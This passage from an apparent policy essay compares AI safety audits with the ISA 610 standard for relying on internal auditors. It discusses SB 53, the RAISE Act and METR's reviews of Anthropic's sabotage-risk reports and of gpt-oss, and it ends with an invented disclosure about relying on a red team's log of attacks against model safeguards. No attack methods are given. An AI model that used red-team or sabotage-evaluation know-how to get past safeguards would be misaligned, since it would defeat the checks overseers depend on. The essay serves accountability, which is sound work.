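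California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require them to hire an outside evaluator, and a developer could truthfully report "third-party involvement" whether an evaluator spent three weeks attacking its model or an afternoon reading its report. The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which probably gives a developer's answers to an evaluator's checklist more weight than they had before.

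New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, under an agreement to bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published safety frameworks and does not require developers to hire an external auditor. Developers in both states can therefore depend entirely on their internal tests, and neither law sets conditions like those in ISA 610 for an auditor who wants to use those tests. The White House accord promises external auditors, but its wording also leaves open when they can rely on a developer's internal tests.

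### What to tell the board and the public

One of the two reporting duties in ISA 610, set out in paragraph 20, requires the external auditor to tell the board, or whoever else oversees management, how it plans to use internal work. This happens at the planning stage, when directors can still object that the auditor is leaving too much to the company. According to METR's published accounts, it discussed the sabotage reports with Anthropic employees in a shared Slack channel and gave its gpt-oss recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group. None of these accounts mentions METR telling either company's board how it would use the internal work.

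Under paragraph 36, the auditor must record in its files the basis for its reliance. The table compares that record with what METR published.

| Required record | Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports | Review of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the internal team's objectivity | None, although METR asked about whistleblowing in 2025 | None |
| Evaluation of the team's competence | Criticism of single tests and arguments | Recommendations on single tests |
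| Evaluation of the team's methods and quality control | Scattered evidence, such as the failed scans | Detailed, for one set of experiments |
| Internal work used, and the reasons | A list of materials, with few reasons | A list of materials |
| Checks on that work | Follow-up questions, one interview in 2025, METR's own results in 2026 | A meeting with researchers and a reading of the final paper |

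METR published nothing on objectivity comparable to the evaluation that ISA 610 requires before any reliance. In other ways, it told the public more than an accounting firm would. Both duties in ISA 610 concern private communications, and a published audit opinion normally doesn't mention internal auditors. METR listed its evidence, its disagreements and the company's power over METR's text, and in March 2026 it also kept a record of the criticisms it had withdrawn after Anthropic revised its report.

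Readers of company accounts don't need these details because inspectors can examine the auditor's files. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Until one exists, nobody outside the engagement can check whether an AI auditor relied sensibly on internal work, so the auditor should publish the main points of its paragraph 36 record.

In the running case, with invented results, the disclosure might read as follows:

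The developer claims that fewer than 1% of attacks from a defined set get past its model's safeguards. Its red team ran 1,000 of these attacks without success, and the auditor used the log in place of part of its own testing. The red team reports to the head of safety, who sets its bonuses without written rules, and its members own shares in the developer. However, none of them worked on the safeguards, and their leader meets a board committee alone every quarter. In a blind test, the team found eight of ten planted weaknesses and raised no false alarms on ten unaltered copies of the model. The auditor read all 1,000 transcripts and found no successful attack. It reran 100 of the attacks, and all failed again. It then ran 270 new attacks, drawn at random from the defined set, against the product on sale, and none succeeded. The auditor took the developer's word that the red team had tested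 the same version of the model. The developer read the auditor's report before publication and removed one passage, about the design of a filter, that does not affect the conclusion. Before testing, the auditor treated success rates of zero and 1% as equally likely. It put the chance that the red team's work would have revealed a real failure at 50%, and the chance that any failure lay where neither side could see it at 2%. On these judgments, the probability that the true rate is 1% is now about 5%. It would be about 8% without the red team's log.

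Readers can see from the last two figures how much the conclusion depends on internal work. The auditor's limit was 5%, so without the log it would have needed to run 339 attacks instead of 270 to support the claim. Readers can use the 8% figure if they distrust the red team, or the counts if they distrust the auditor's probabilities.

If a developer objects to publishing how it pays its testers, the auditor could give the board the full details and tell the public only that the head of safety controls the testers' bonuses. The auditor should not leave this out entirely, because it is one reason the auditor gave the log only a 50% chance of being sound.
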